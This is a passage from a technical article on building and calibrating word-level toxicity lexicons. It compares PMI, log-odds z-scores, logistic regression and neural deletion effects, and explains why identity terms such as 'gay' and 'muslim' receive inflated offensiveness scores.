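| Matching messages to identical training messages | 0.6107 | 0.0075 |
| Word scoring | 0.6221 | 0.0114 |
| Profanity in other languages | 0.6256 | 0.0035 |
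| Targeting and refinement | 0.6441 | 0.0185 |

The last step raised macro F1 more, but it includes several rules, such as checking whether "you" or "I" comes before an insult, so word scoring could still be the most useful single rule. The gains are also too small to show which rule is most useful. If the test set has the same mix of classes as the training data, only about three of its 5,375 messages are extremist, and classifying one more of them correctly could raise macro F1 by more than any of these steps did.

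Minimum counts protect only against chance associations. Wiegand and colleagues describe a Twitter dataset in which many of the abusive posts are sexist remarks about sport. "Football" occurs 90 times in that dataset, 95% of the time in abusive posts, so the word would easily pass the cutoffs in both systems.

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the share with the base rate:

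PMI = ln(share / base rate)

In the toy corpus, "idiot" has a PMI of 2.68, "muslim" 1.24 and "the" 0. A neutral word gets 0 whatever the base rate, which makes PMI easier to compare across datasets than the share. Guragain and colleagues used the same ratio without the logarithm, with a cutoff of 5, to pick typical words of rare classes when generating extra training messages. Subtracting a word's PMI with the non-toxic class from its PMI with the toxic class gives the unsmoothed log-ratio.

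PMI does not correct for rare words. Any word that occurs only in toxic text scores ln 19, or 2.94, so a typo that occurs once ranks above "idiot". *Competency Problems* (2021) notes that a strict PMI ranking would return words that occur only once, and that researchers had handled this with arbitrary cutoffs. It proposes a statistical test that combines how often a word occurs with how strongly it is associated with a label.

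### Log-odds with a prior and a z-score

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed a similar solution while looking for words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. Subtracting one party's word rates from the other's ranked "to" and "the" near the top. Log-odds ratios instead favored obscure words, such as a form of "bankruptcy". *Fightin' Words* argues that excluding words below a minimum count doesn't solve this, because the most extreme words are then the ones just above the minimum.

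Their method smooths the counts, calculates a log-odds ratio and divides it by its standard error:

δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

variance ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)

z = δ / √variance

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in toxic and non-toxic text, and n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of tokens. The method adds α₀ imaginary tokens to each class, and α of them are the word being scored. Statisticians call these imaginary tokens a Dirichlet prior, which is "informative" if α is proportional to how common the word is in general, as in proportional smoothing. The odds compare the word with all other words, so δ is almost the same as the log-ratio for all but the most common words.

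The table applies the formulas to the toy corpus with 10,000 imaginary tokens per class and adds a slur that occurs five times, always in toxic comments.

| Word | Toxic | Non-toxic | Share | PMI | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 60 | 18 | 0.77 | 2.68 | 3.64 | 14.2 |
| muslim | 20 | 90 | 0.18 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 4.8 |
| the | 1,000 | 18,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rare slur | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2.94 | 6.18 | 2.2 |
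| seen once, toxic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.94 | 6.18 | 1.0 |
| seen once, non-toxic | 0 | 1 | 0 | −∞ | −1.15 | −0.2 |

The z-score deals well with words that occur once. By convention, a z-score between −1.96 and 1.96 could easily be due to chance, and both of those words fall well inside that range.

But a z-score measures how strong the evidence is that the two rates differ, not how much they differ. "Muslim" gets more than twice the z-score of the slur because it is more common. With ten times as much text in the same proportions, its z-score would be over 15, though people would be using the word in the same way. Sorting a toxicity lexicon by z-score therefore moves common identity terms up and rare slurs down. It is better to use the z-score to select words with enough evidence, then score them by log-ratio.

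The choice of prior also affects the scores. With one imaginary occurrence per word, "the" gets a z-score of −12, because add-one smoothing shifts its rate slightly and even a small shift in such a common word produces a large z-score. In the Senate speeches, the informative prior removed "the", "you" and "not" from the top Republican words and brought in "infant" and "brutal". As with naive Bayes, counting comments is safer than counting tokens, since the toxic comment that repeats "cheese" 300 times would otherwise give that word a z-score of 28.

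*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) used the informative version to compare toxic and non-toxic tweets within each country. Common profanities are likely to top such a list everywhere, so it then kept only words that were unusually frequent in one country's toxic tweets. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) used equal smoothing for every word, but computed z separately on two benchmarks and ranked words by the lower of the two scores. This would also be useful for merged toxicity datasets, since a word that leans towards toxic text in only one of them would rank lower.

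### Logistic regression weights

All the methods so far score each word from its own counts. Logistic regression considers the words together. It estimates the probability that a comment is toxic as

P(toxic) = S(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where S is the sigmoid function, xᵢ is 1 if the comment contains word i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that word's weight. Naive Bayes also adds up one number per word, but logistic regression adjusts all the weights at once until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. A word gets a large weight only if it helps to predict toxicity once the other words are taken into account. Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*, treat such weights as toxicity levels when their program condBERT chooses which words to replace.

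Whether this helps an identity term depends on what else the toxic comments contain. Suppose "muslim" and "idiot" appear together in 20 comments in the toy corpus, 15 of them toxic. Only 5 of the other 90 comments with "muslim" are toxic, which is close to the base rate. Naive Bayes without smoothing gives "muslim" a log-ratio of 1.39. A logistic regression on these two words gives it a weight of about 0.02, because "idiot" accounts for nearly all of the extra toxicity.

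Now suppose the two words never appear in the same comment. Nothing else in the model explains the 20 toxic comments that mention Muslims, so "muslim" gets a weight of 1.46. This happens when people attack a group without using common insults. One post may call for deportations and another may talk about crime, and the group's name may be the only word they share.

Kennedy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, 2,027 of them hateful, and took their 25 identity words from its top features. Fitting the weights together therefore hadn't kept identity words from scoring high. They chose this data because it contains hateful rhetoric as well as slurs, and I expect joint fitting to help least with such rhetoric.

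Rare words are a problem for logistic regression because the best-fitting weight for a word that occurs only in toxic comments is infinite. The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. With a common setting, which adds half the square of each weight to the error, a word that occurs only in one toxic comment gets a weight of about 0.9, and a word that occurs only in 50 toxic comments gets about 5.1. The penalty also splits the weight equally between words that always appear together, so a harmless word that always appears with an insult, and the insult itself, each get half.

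### Word effects in neural models

A neural classifier has no fixed weight for each word, but people can measure how its output changes when they delete one:

effect = average of [s(x) − s(x without the word)]

Here s(x) is the model's toxicity score for comment x. In a logistic regression, deleting a word always lowers the log-odds by its weight. In a neural model, the change depends on the rest of the comment, so the average has to cover many comments. Deletion can also underrate a word. If a comment contains two insults, deleting one may barely change the score.

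Kennedy and colleagues reduced the influence of any particular context by replacing the neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model. They applied this method to a BERT classifier trained on the Gab posts. About half of the 20 words with the largest average effects were slurs, and the rest included "mosques", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim". The classifier relied heavily on these words even though BERT can take context into account.

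*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) measures the effect of deleting a word in bits, using only comments from one class. If the deletion halves the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the effect is one bit. On the tweets that Davidson and colleagues labelled, racial and homophobic slurs were the strongest signs of hate speech, while terms from African American English were among the signs of the class for offensive tweets that aren't hate speech.

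A word can also be scored by adding it to text. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, inserted words at random positions in 10,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments and measured how much a BERT model's toxicity probability rose. The average rise was 6 percentage points for 13 identity terms, 31 points for the ten words with the highest PMI, and 41 points for ten words chosen with a measure of how much the model's predictions depended on each word. The PMI list included "nipple" and "lick", while the model-based list included "stupid" and "idiot", so PMI seems to have favoured words that rarely occur outside abuse over more common insults.

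An average of 6 points over 13 terms can hide a large effect for one of them. The same model gave a probability of 0.85 to "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people". *UNMASK* (2026) reports much larger effects on CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites. Removing sexual orientation terms lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by an average of 49 percentage points in BERT and 48 in a similar model, RoBERTa. The two results come from different datasets and different tests. Inserting a word into random comments mostly tests the word by itself, while removing it from real comments also measures how it combines with the words people use around it.

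The quickest option is to run the model once on each word alone, as a one-word comment. The resulting score is a poor guide to the word's effect in a sentence, and it may be unreliable if the training data contained few comments that short.

### Learning from labelled words

Wiegand and colleagues asked people to judge the words themselves instead of using post labels. They took 500 each of negative nouns, verbs and adjectives from an existing lexicon and added 150 common abusive words. Five crowd workers judged each word, and it counted as abusive only if at least four of them said it was. This gave 551 abusive words out of 1,650.

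They then trained a classifier to recognise abusive words. It used dictionary definitions, usage labels such as "derogatory", and word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the contexts a word appears in. It also used star ratings, since words that are common in one-star reviews of people are often abusive, and how often a noun appeared on Twitter in the pattern "called me a …". They applied the classifier to the negative words in Wiktionary to produce a lexicon of 2,989 abusive words.

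They also ranked the 1,650 words using 115,643 labelled Wikipedia comments, to see whether labelled posts could do the same job. The table gives the F1 score for telling abusive words from other negative words.

| Source of information | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the larger class | 40.0 |
| PMI with abusive posts | 62.2 |
| Embeddings combined with labelled posts | 65.8 |
| Embeddings and the "called me a …" pattern, without labelled words | 74.0 |
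| Best classifier trained on labelled words | 81.6 |

Wiegand and colleagues gave the two methods based on labelled posts the best possible cutoff, which favoured those methods in the comparison. The result is therefore good evidence that post labels are a poor substitute for word labels. The comparison doesn't directly test identity terms, because all the candidates were negative words. However, restricting the candidates this way is useful because it should keep most neutral identity terms out of the lexicon before scoring begins.

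The lexicon also worked better than conventional classifiers on unfamiliar data. When trained and tested on the same Wikipedia comments, a classifier based on the lexicon got an F1 of 78.4, against 90.0 for the best conventional classifier. When trained on other datasets and tested on Wikipedia, the lexicon classifier averaged 72.1 and the best conventional classifier 59.3. The conventional classifiers had learned words like "football", which are only useful in one dataset.

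Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, where they looked for the toxic parts of comments already known to be toxic. They built lexicons by scoring each word by the share of its occurrences that annotators had highlighted. On posts from Twitter and Gab, a lexicon built from the same kind of posts got an F1 of 64.7, while one built from news comments got 24.6. The smaller version of Wiegand and colleagues' lexicon, built without either dataset, got 47.4.

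### Choosing a method

For examining a labelled dataset, the informative z-score works well as a filter and the log-ratio as a score. Logistic regression is also useful here, because a word whose weight is much lower than its log-ratio probably has that log-ratio because of the words around it. For finding abuse in new kinds of text, the evidence favours a lexicon built from judgements about words. Deletion and insertion are most useful for finding out what an existing classifier has learned, including its biases.

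| Method | Data needed | Rare words | Harmless words that accompany abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes score | Labelled posts | Depends heavily on the smoothing | High scores |
| Toxic share with a minimum count | Labelled posts or highlighted passages | Left out below the minimum | High shares with post labels; lower with highlighting |
| PMI | Labelled posts | Extreme scores without a cutoff | High scores |
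| Informative log-odds with z-score | Labelled posts, ideally with background text | Close to 0 | High z-scores, especially for common words |
| Logistic regression | Labelled posts | Small weights with a penalty | Low weights if other words explain the abuse; otherwise high |
| Deletion or insertion in a neural model | A trained classifier and sample comments | Unreliable if the training data had few examples | Large effects if the classifier relies on them |
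| Classifier trained on labelled words | Word judgements, dictionaries and unlabelled text | Can score words absent from labelled posts | Mostly excluded if the candidates are all negative words |

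## What the score means and how to calibrate it

Without smoothing, "muslim" has an offensiveness score of 0.80 in the toy corpus. This score is the answer to only the first question in this table, though someone who finds it in a lexicon could mistake it for the answer to any of the others.

| Question | How to answer it | Answer for "muslim" |
|---|---|---|
| How much more common is the word in toxic text? | Divide its toxic rate by its non-toxic rate | 4 times as common, which gives the score of 0.80 |
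| How likely is a comment that contains it to be toxic? | Combine the ratio with the base rate | 18% in the toy corpus |
| How offensive do people find it? | Ask them | Presumably not at all, for most people |
| How much harm would printing it do? | Look at the sentence, the readers and the setting | There is no single answer |

### From a score to a probability

To get the odds that a word's occurrence is in toxic text, one multiplies its ratio by the base-rate odds. For "muslim" this gives

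4 × 20,000/360,000 = 0.222

Odds of 0.222 correspond to a probability of 0.222/1.222, or 18%, which matches the counts, since 20 of the word's 110 occurrences are in toxic comments. The share of comments containing the word that are toxic can differ if some comments repeat it. The score of 0.80 would be the right probability only if half of all text were toxic.

For a lexicon that gives scores without counts, the same correction is

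probability = s·b / (s·b + (1 − s)(1 − b))

where s is the score and b is the base rate on the platform where someone wants to use the lexicon. The table shows how much b matters.

| Share of text that is toxic | "muslim" (score 0.80) | "idiot" (score 0.984) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 38% |
| 5.3% (toy corpus) | 18% | 77% |
| 30% | 63% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |

Published scores often come from data with far more abuse than an ordinary platform has. Alavi and colleagues' merged English data was about 44% offensive. In that data, "idiots" scored 0.8843, a ratio of 7.6. On a platform where 5% of the text is offensive, the odds that an occurrence of the word is in offensive text would be 7.6 × 5/95, or 0.4, which is a probability of 29%.

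Users can convert a classifier's probabilities from one base rate to another by multiplying the odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a version of this rule, assuming that only the mix of the two classes has changed. Here, that means toxic comments look the same on both platforms, and so do acceptable ones. This assumption would fail on a forum for Muslims, where people constantly use "muslim" in friendly comments. The word's ratio there would be much lower than 4, and changing b would not correct for that.

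The new base rate may also be unknown. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker estimate it from unlabelled data. They start with the old base rate, correct every item's probability, take the average as the new base rate, and repeat until the estimate stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on equal numbers of both classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated 14.7% on average, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true share gave 94.0%.

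The method needs reasonably accurate initial probabilities, which naive Bayes rarely provides. Labelling a random sample of comments from the new platform is safer. If 25 out of 500 are toxic, the true rate is probably between 3.4% and 7.3%.

### How much evidence is behind a score

Suppose a much larger collection has the same balance of toxic and non-toxic text as the toy corpus. One word occurs 5 times in it, once in a toxic comment, and another occurs 5,000 times, 1,000 of them in toxic comments. Both words have a toxic share of 20% and an unsmoothed score of 0.82.

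A 95% confidence interval shows how different the evidence is. The textbook formula for a proportion fails for the rare word, because it gives a lower limit below zero. Wilson's formula works better with small counts:

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the word's toxic share, n is its number of occurrences and z is 1.96. For the rare word, the interval for the share runs from 4% to 62%, or scores from 0.40 to 0.97, so the word could be harmless or a strong insult. For the common word, the interval runs from 19% to 21%, or scores from 0.81 to 0.83. Both intervals assume that the occurrences are independent, so they are too narrow if one person wrote many of the comments.

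Intervals are awkward in a lexicon that needs one number per word. Shrinkage solves this by moving each share towards the average, and moving it further when there is less evidence. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, recommend

shrunken share = (k + b·m) / (n + m)

where k is the number of toxic occurrences, b is the base rate and m controls the amount of shrinkage. They point out that the common alternative, (k + 1)/(n + 2), pulls estimates towards ½, which makes little sense when one class is rare.

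They suggest choosing m so that b·m is about 10, which would make m = 190 in the toy corpus. The table compares this with m = 10 and converts the results for m = 10 back into scores.

| Word | Toxic | Non-toxic | Share | Shrunken, m = 190 | Shrunken, m = 10 | Score, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 60 | 18 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| muslim | 20 | 90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
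| rare slur | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| seen once, toxic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| seen once, non-toxic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| never seen | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

An m of 190 shrinks the shares far too much here. It puts the rare slur below "muslim" and cuts the share for "idiot" by two-thirds. Zadrozny and Elkan were predicting which past donors would give to a charity again, and nearly everyone's chance of donating was close to the 5% average. Words' toxic shares vary much more than those chances did, so they need less shrinkage. A developer can try several values of m and keep the one whose shrunken shares best predict the labels of new comments.

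Setting m to 10 also fixes the fault in Robinson's formula, because a word seen once, in a non-toxic comment, then scores 0.47 instead of 0.25.

### Combining the words in a comment

To score a whole comment, naive Bayes adds the words' log-ratios to the log of the base-rate odds. Averaging the offensiveness scores instead works badly, because one word at 0.98 among nineteen neutral words gives an average of 0.52.

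When two words tend to occur together, adding their log-ratios counts much of the same evidence twice. Suppose the toy corpus has 1,000 toxic and 18,000 non-toxic comments, and that "brain" and "dead" occur only in the phrase "brain dead", in 8 toxic comments and 18 non-toxic ones. Each word then has a ratio of 8 and a log-ratio of 2.08. A comment with the phrase should have odds of 8/18 of being toxic, or a probability of 31%. Naive Bayes adds 2.08 twice, which multiplies the base-rate odds of 1/18 by 64 instead of 8 and gives a probability of 78%.

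The error grows with comment length. If a comment contains ten words with a ratio of 1.5 each, naive Bayes gives a 76% probability of toxicity. With twenty such words it gives 99.5%, even if they are all ordinary words for one often-disputed topic. Bennett presents evidence in *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* that the probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer. Zadrozny and Elkan agree that the probabilities are too extreme, but add that naive Bayes tends to rank examples correctly. A moderator can therefore often use it to pick the worst comments in a queue, but not to estimate how many comments in the queue are toxic.

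Some moderators skip the log-ratios and count listed words. Eisenstein proves that this gives the same decisions as naive Bayes if all listed words are equally strong evidence, unlisted words are neutral, both classes are equally common, and the words on each of the two opposed lists make up the same share of text overall. A list of offensive words usually has no opposing list of friendly words, so the last condition fails and long comments collect more hits just because they are long.

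His analysis also shows why a longer list may not be better. Expected accuracy depends on γ·√(2Ns), where N is the length of the text, s is the share of words that each list covers, and γ measures how strongly listed words favour their own class. A listed word is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times as common in its own class as in the other, which is three times as common if γ is 0.5. If a developer doubles s by adding weaker words, and γ falls from 0.5 to 0.35, expected accuracy stays about the same.

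Eisenstein then gave each listed word its own weight without using any labels. He assumed that a strongly positive word should rarely appear near negative ones. On IMDB film reviews, counting words ranked a random positive review above a random negative one 81% of the time, and using his weights raised this to 88%. Logistic regression trained on labelled reviews reached 96%, so labelled data is the better choice when it is available.

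### Calibrating with held-out comments

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates of toxicity. For example, about 80% of the comments it gives an 80% probability of being toxic should be toxic. Checking this requires labelled comments that were not used to compute the word scores.

1. Set aside a random sample of labelled comments before counting any words.
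2. Use the lexicon to calculate a probability for each of them, including the base rate.
3. Sort the comments into bins by probability, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
4. For each bin, plot the average predicted probability against the share that is actually toxic. This is a reliability diagram, and the points for a calibrated classifier lie along the diagonal.
5. Fit a correction on part of the sample and test it on the rest.

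Zadrozny and Elkan say that naive Bayes doesn't need separate data for calibration, and they trained and calibrated their classifier on the same 95,412 records. But it used only seven attributes. A lexicon has thousands of words, many of which occur in only one comment, and such a word always fits that comment's label perfectly.

A developer can check individual words the same way, by taking all the words that score about 0.8 and counting them in the held-out comments. They should be about four times as common in toxic comments as in the rest. Words with extreme scores and low counts will usually show a smaller difference in frequency than their scores imply, since some of them got those scores by luck.

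Expected calibration error summarises a reliability diagram in one number, the average gap between the predicted and actual shares, with each bin weighted by its number of comments. This invented example uses three bins and 1,000 comments.

| Predicted probability | Comments | Average prediction | Actually toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 900 | 0.01 | 18 (2%) |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 40 | 0.50 | 8 (20%) |
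| 0.9 to 1 | 60 | 0.98 | 27 (45%) |

The error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.06 × 0.53, or 0.053, even though more than half of the comments that a moderator would delete with near certainty are acceptable. The 900 easy comments keep the average low. A useless classifier that gave every comment a probability of 5.3% would have an error of 0. The overall figure can also hide larger errors for particular groups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) reports an overall error of 0.013 for a classifier with errors of 0.039 to 0.144 on comments that mention identity groups.

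#### Platt scaling

Platt scaling corrects the probabilities with a smooth curve:

P(toxic) = 1 / (1 + e^(A·f + B))

Here f is the classifier's output, and a program chooses A and B to fit the held-out labels. To avoid overconfidence, it replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets, (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. With 53 toxic and 947 non-toxic comments, the targets are 0.982 and 0.001.

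Platt's S-shaped curve suits some classifiers better than others. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared ten kinds of classifier and found that naive Bayes pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, while some others push theirs towards the middle. Platt's curve corrects the push towards the middle. It still helped naive Bayes, but they concluded that it was the wrong shape. In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) report that such a curve can easily make naive Bayes's probabilities worse, and they propose a more flexible one.

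If f is the log-odds instead of the probability, Platt scaling can shrink extreme values directly. For example, with A at −0.3 and B at 0, it turns a probability of 0.999 into 0.89. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a one-parameter version works surprisingly well for neural networks.

#### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of toxicity never falls as the score rises. A program sorts the held-out comments from lowest to highest score and writes down 1 for each toxic comment and 0 for each acceptable one. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the program averages the two, along with any values already averaged with either, and repeats this until the values never fall. Labels of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 become 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1.

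Isotonic regression can correct the kind of distortion that naive Bayes produces, but it overfits small samples. In the example, the highest-scoring comment gets a probability of 100% based on one label. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration cases, and that isotonic regression was at least as good with 1,000 or more. Toxicity data may need more than 1,000 cases. In seven of their eight datasets, the positive class made up at least 11% of cases, whereas 1,000 comments from the toy corpus would include only about 53 toxic ones.

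*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) suggests labelling extra comments from rare score ranges to get more information from the labels. The rare high scores are usually the ones that matter to moderators. To estimate the overall share of toxic comments, a developer then has to weight each range by its true frequency.

Neither method can reverse the order of two comments. If a friendly comment about Muslims scores higher than a mild insult, it will still have at least as high a probability after calibration.

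#### Using a calibration somewhere else

Calibration on one platform may not hold on another. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits* (2021) used a classifier to find political comments on Reddit. A comment with a given score was much more likely to be political in a political forum than elsewhere, so the researchers calibrated the two kinds of forum separately.

Wu and Resnick describe two assumptions for estimating toxicity without new labels. One is that a given score always corresponds to the same probability of toxicity. If scores rise on the new platform, the estimated share of toxic comments then rises only moderately. The other is that scores within each class keep the same distribution, as in the base-rate correction. This assumption amplifies any change and can push the estimate to 0% or 100%. They calibrated Perspective on labelled comments from August 2021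 and estimated that 12.93% of comments in 2022 news discussions were toxic on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter and 7.75% on Reddit. The choice of assumption matters less when the classifier is accurate, which is a reason to be careful with word lists.

### Choosing a threshold

Once the probabilities are reasonably accurate, the threshold for deleting a comment depends on the costs of the two errors. If correct decisions cost nothing, Elkan's rule is to delete when the probability is at least

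cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 0.8 if wrongly deleting a comment is four times as bad as leaving a toxic one up, and 0.2 if the reverse is true. The harm from a mistake can also differ between comments. Missing a death threat is worse than missing a mild insult, so possible threats should have a lower threshold.

In the toy corpus, a comment containing a word with an offensiveness score of 0.5 has a 5.3% chance of being toxic. By the rule, deleting every such comment makes sense only if missing a toxic comment is at least 18 times as bad as deleting a harmless one. If the two errors were equally bad, the word would need a ratio of at least 18, or a score of about 0.95. "Idiot" scores that high, but "muslim" doesn't.

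Elkan advises against applying the formula directly to naive Bayes, because its probabilities are so unreliable. It is better to try different thresholds on held-out comments and choose the one with the lowest total cost.

Another approach is to set the threshold so that a classifier flags as many comments as people do, though it can still flag different comments than they would. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined 1.25 million news comments rated by crowd workers. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, the language model Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these groups, respectively. The paper also tested seven language models on a smaller sample, with thresholds set to match the human total. Depending on the model, non-toxic comments with at least four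 second-person words were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none.

### Checking scores against human judgements

Calibration can make the 18% for "muslim" accurate, and more data can narrow the interval around it. But the figure will still describe how people in one corpus used the word. It can't show whether the word itself is offensive, because the labels don't record that.

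To check the scores against human judgment, a developer could draw words from every part of the score range, ask several people to rate each one without seeing its score, and look at the words whose scores and ratings differ most. Words with high scores and low ratings are probably harmless words that appear in abuse. Words with low scores and high ratings are probably insults that the labellers missed or that people rarely use, like the Persian word for "weak woman" that Alavi and colleagues' method scored at 0.53. The raters will also disagree with each other, so the developer needs a rule such as Wiegand and colleagues' four votes out of five.

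Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) ran a similar check on longer passages in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*. They asked people to rate the civility of 219 excerpts from three American news programmes, each about 200 words long, with two raters per excerpt. The correlation between raters was at least 0.65 for every pair, while the correlation between the ratings and Perspective's scores was 0.51. People found MSNBC's programme less civil than PBS's, but Perspective ranked them the other way round. Perspective also had trouble with sarcasm, and gave 0.12 out of 1 to an MSNBC excerpt that people had rated 7.5 out of 10 for incivility.

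Even a reliable rating of a word can't determine how much harm it would do in a given text. A slur may inform readers about a crime in a court report or be part of a bullying campaign in a message to a teenager. People can also do serious harm without using offensive words, for example by posting a stranger's home address and inviting others to visit at night.

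## Why neutral and identity words get high scores

In the Wikipedia comments, "gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Dixon and colleagues report both percentages for 13 identity terms in their training data. Converting them to offensiveness scores also requires the share of comments that are toxic, which was 9.6% in their test set from the same collection.

Out of 100,000 comments, then, 9,600 are toxic, and 3% of those (288) contain "gay". The word appears in 500 comments altogether, so the other 212 are non-toxic. They make up 0.235% of the 90,400 non-toxic comments, so the score is 3/(3 + 0.235), or 0.93. Of the comments that contain "gay", 58% (288/500) are toxic.

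| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Score | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 0.90 | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.85 | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.75 | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.69 | 19% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.69 | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.57 | 12% |
| islam | 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.56 | 12% |
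| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.54 | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.50 | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 0.47 | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.39 | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.24 | 3% |

In *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) counted comments in the full collection and got similar shares. Of the 868 comments with "gay", 57.4% were toxic, compared with 34.4% of the 202 with "homosexual" and 13.1% of the 1,123 with "black". They also counted comments with "Mexican" (21.6% toxic) and "blind" (14.8%), which convert to scores of 0.72 and 0.62. The scores in the table are approximate because Dixon and colleagues round to one significant digit. The true score for "muslim" could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.76.

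Six of the 13 terms score well above the neutral point, while "heterosexual" and "bisexual" score below it. An explanation therefore has to cover both the high scores and the differences between identity terms.

### Why "bisexual" does badly in a neural model

Dixon and colleagues also trained a neural network on these comments and measured its false positives on simple invented sentences. They plot the results for 50 terms, apparently from the highest false positive rate to the lowest. "Bisexual" comes second, behind "queer" and ahead of "gay", even though it should be the safest word in the table according to its score. "Muslim" comes 29th.

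Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, found something similar in an early version of Perspective. Their figures imply that a harmless test sentence with "bisexual" scored higher than a harmless sentence about another group about 85% of the time, while one with "straight" did so 24% of the time. With no bias, both figures would be 50%.

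The mismatch arises partly because the low score rests on very little evidence. "Bisexual" appears in about 38 of the 127,820 training comments, and only about one of those is toxic. A 95% interval for the toxic share runs from 0.5% to 13.5%, which corresponds to scores from 0.04 to 0.60. The network also has few examples to learn from, so wrongly treating "bisexual" as toxic worsens its predictions on fewer than 40 training comments. Dixon and colleagues say that with too few examples, a model has no error signal that would force it to distinguish harmless uses from abusive ones.

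The other reason is probably that a neural network gives similar embeddings to words that people use in similar contexts, so what it learns about one word affects how it scores the others. "Bisexual" is likely to be close to "gay" and "homosexual", which appear in hundreds of toxic comments, so the network may treat it like them. Dixon and colleagues don't test this, but the order of their terms fits: the first six are "queer", "bisexual", "transgender", "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". "Heterosexual" fits less well, since it also appears in similar contexts but comes 22nd.

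A low count-based score is therefore poor evidence that a neural classifier will treat a word fairly.

### Some groups attract more abuse

The most obvious cause of high scores is that people often attack some groups. The CivilComments data is useful for checking this because raters marked which groups each comment mentioned, regardless of its wording. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019) reports that 14.9% of the comments that mentioned at least one group were toxic, compared with 6.8% of the others. Borkan and colleagues give figures for particular groups, and the last column of the table shows these as scores.

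| Group mentioned | Comments | Toxic share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% | 0.82 |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% | 0.77 |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% | 0.76 |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% | 0.67 |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% | 0.65 |
| All comments | 1,804,875 | 8.0% | 0.50 |

A word's score can also rise because of the topic it belongs to, even if nobody is attacking the people it names. Few people go online to attack heterosexuals, yet comments that mention them are toxic nearly three times as often as average. Writers probably mention heterosexuality mostly in arguments about homosexuality, and those arguments are hostile.

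### Researchers collect data by searching for abuse

Random samples contain little abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Someone who wants thousands of abusive examples without labelling a million tweets has to search for them, and the search terms affect which words get high scores.

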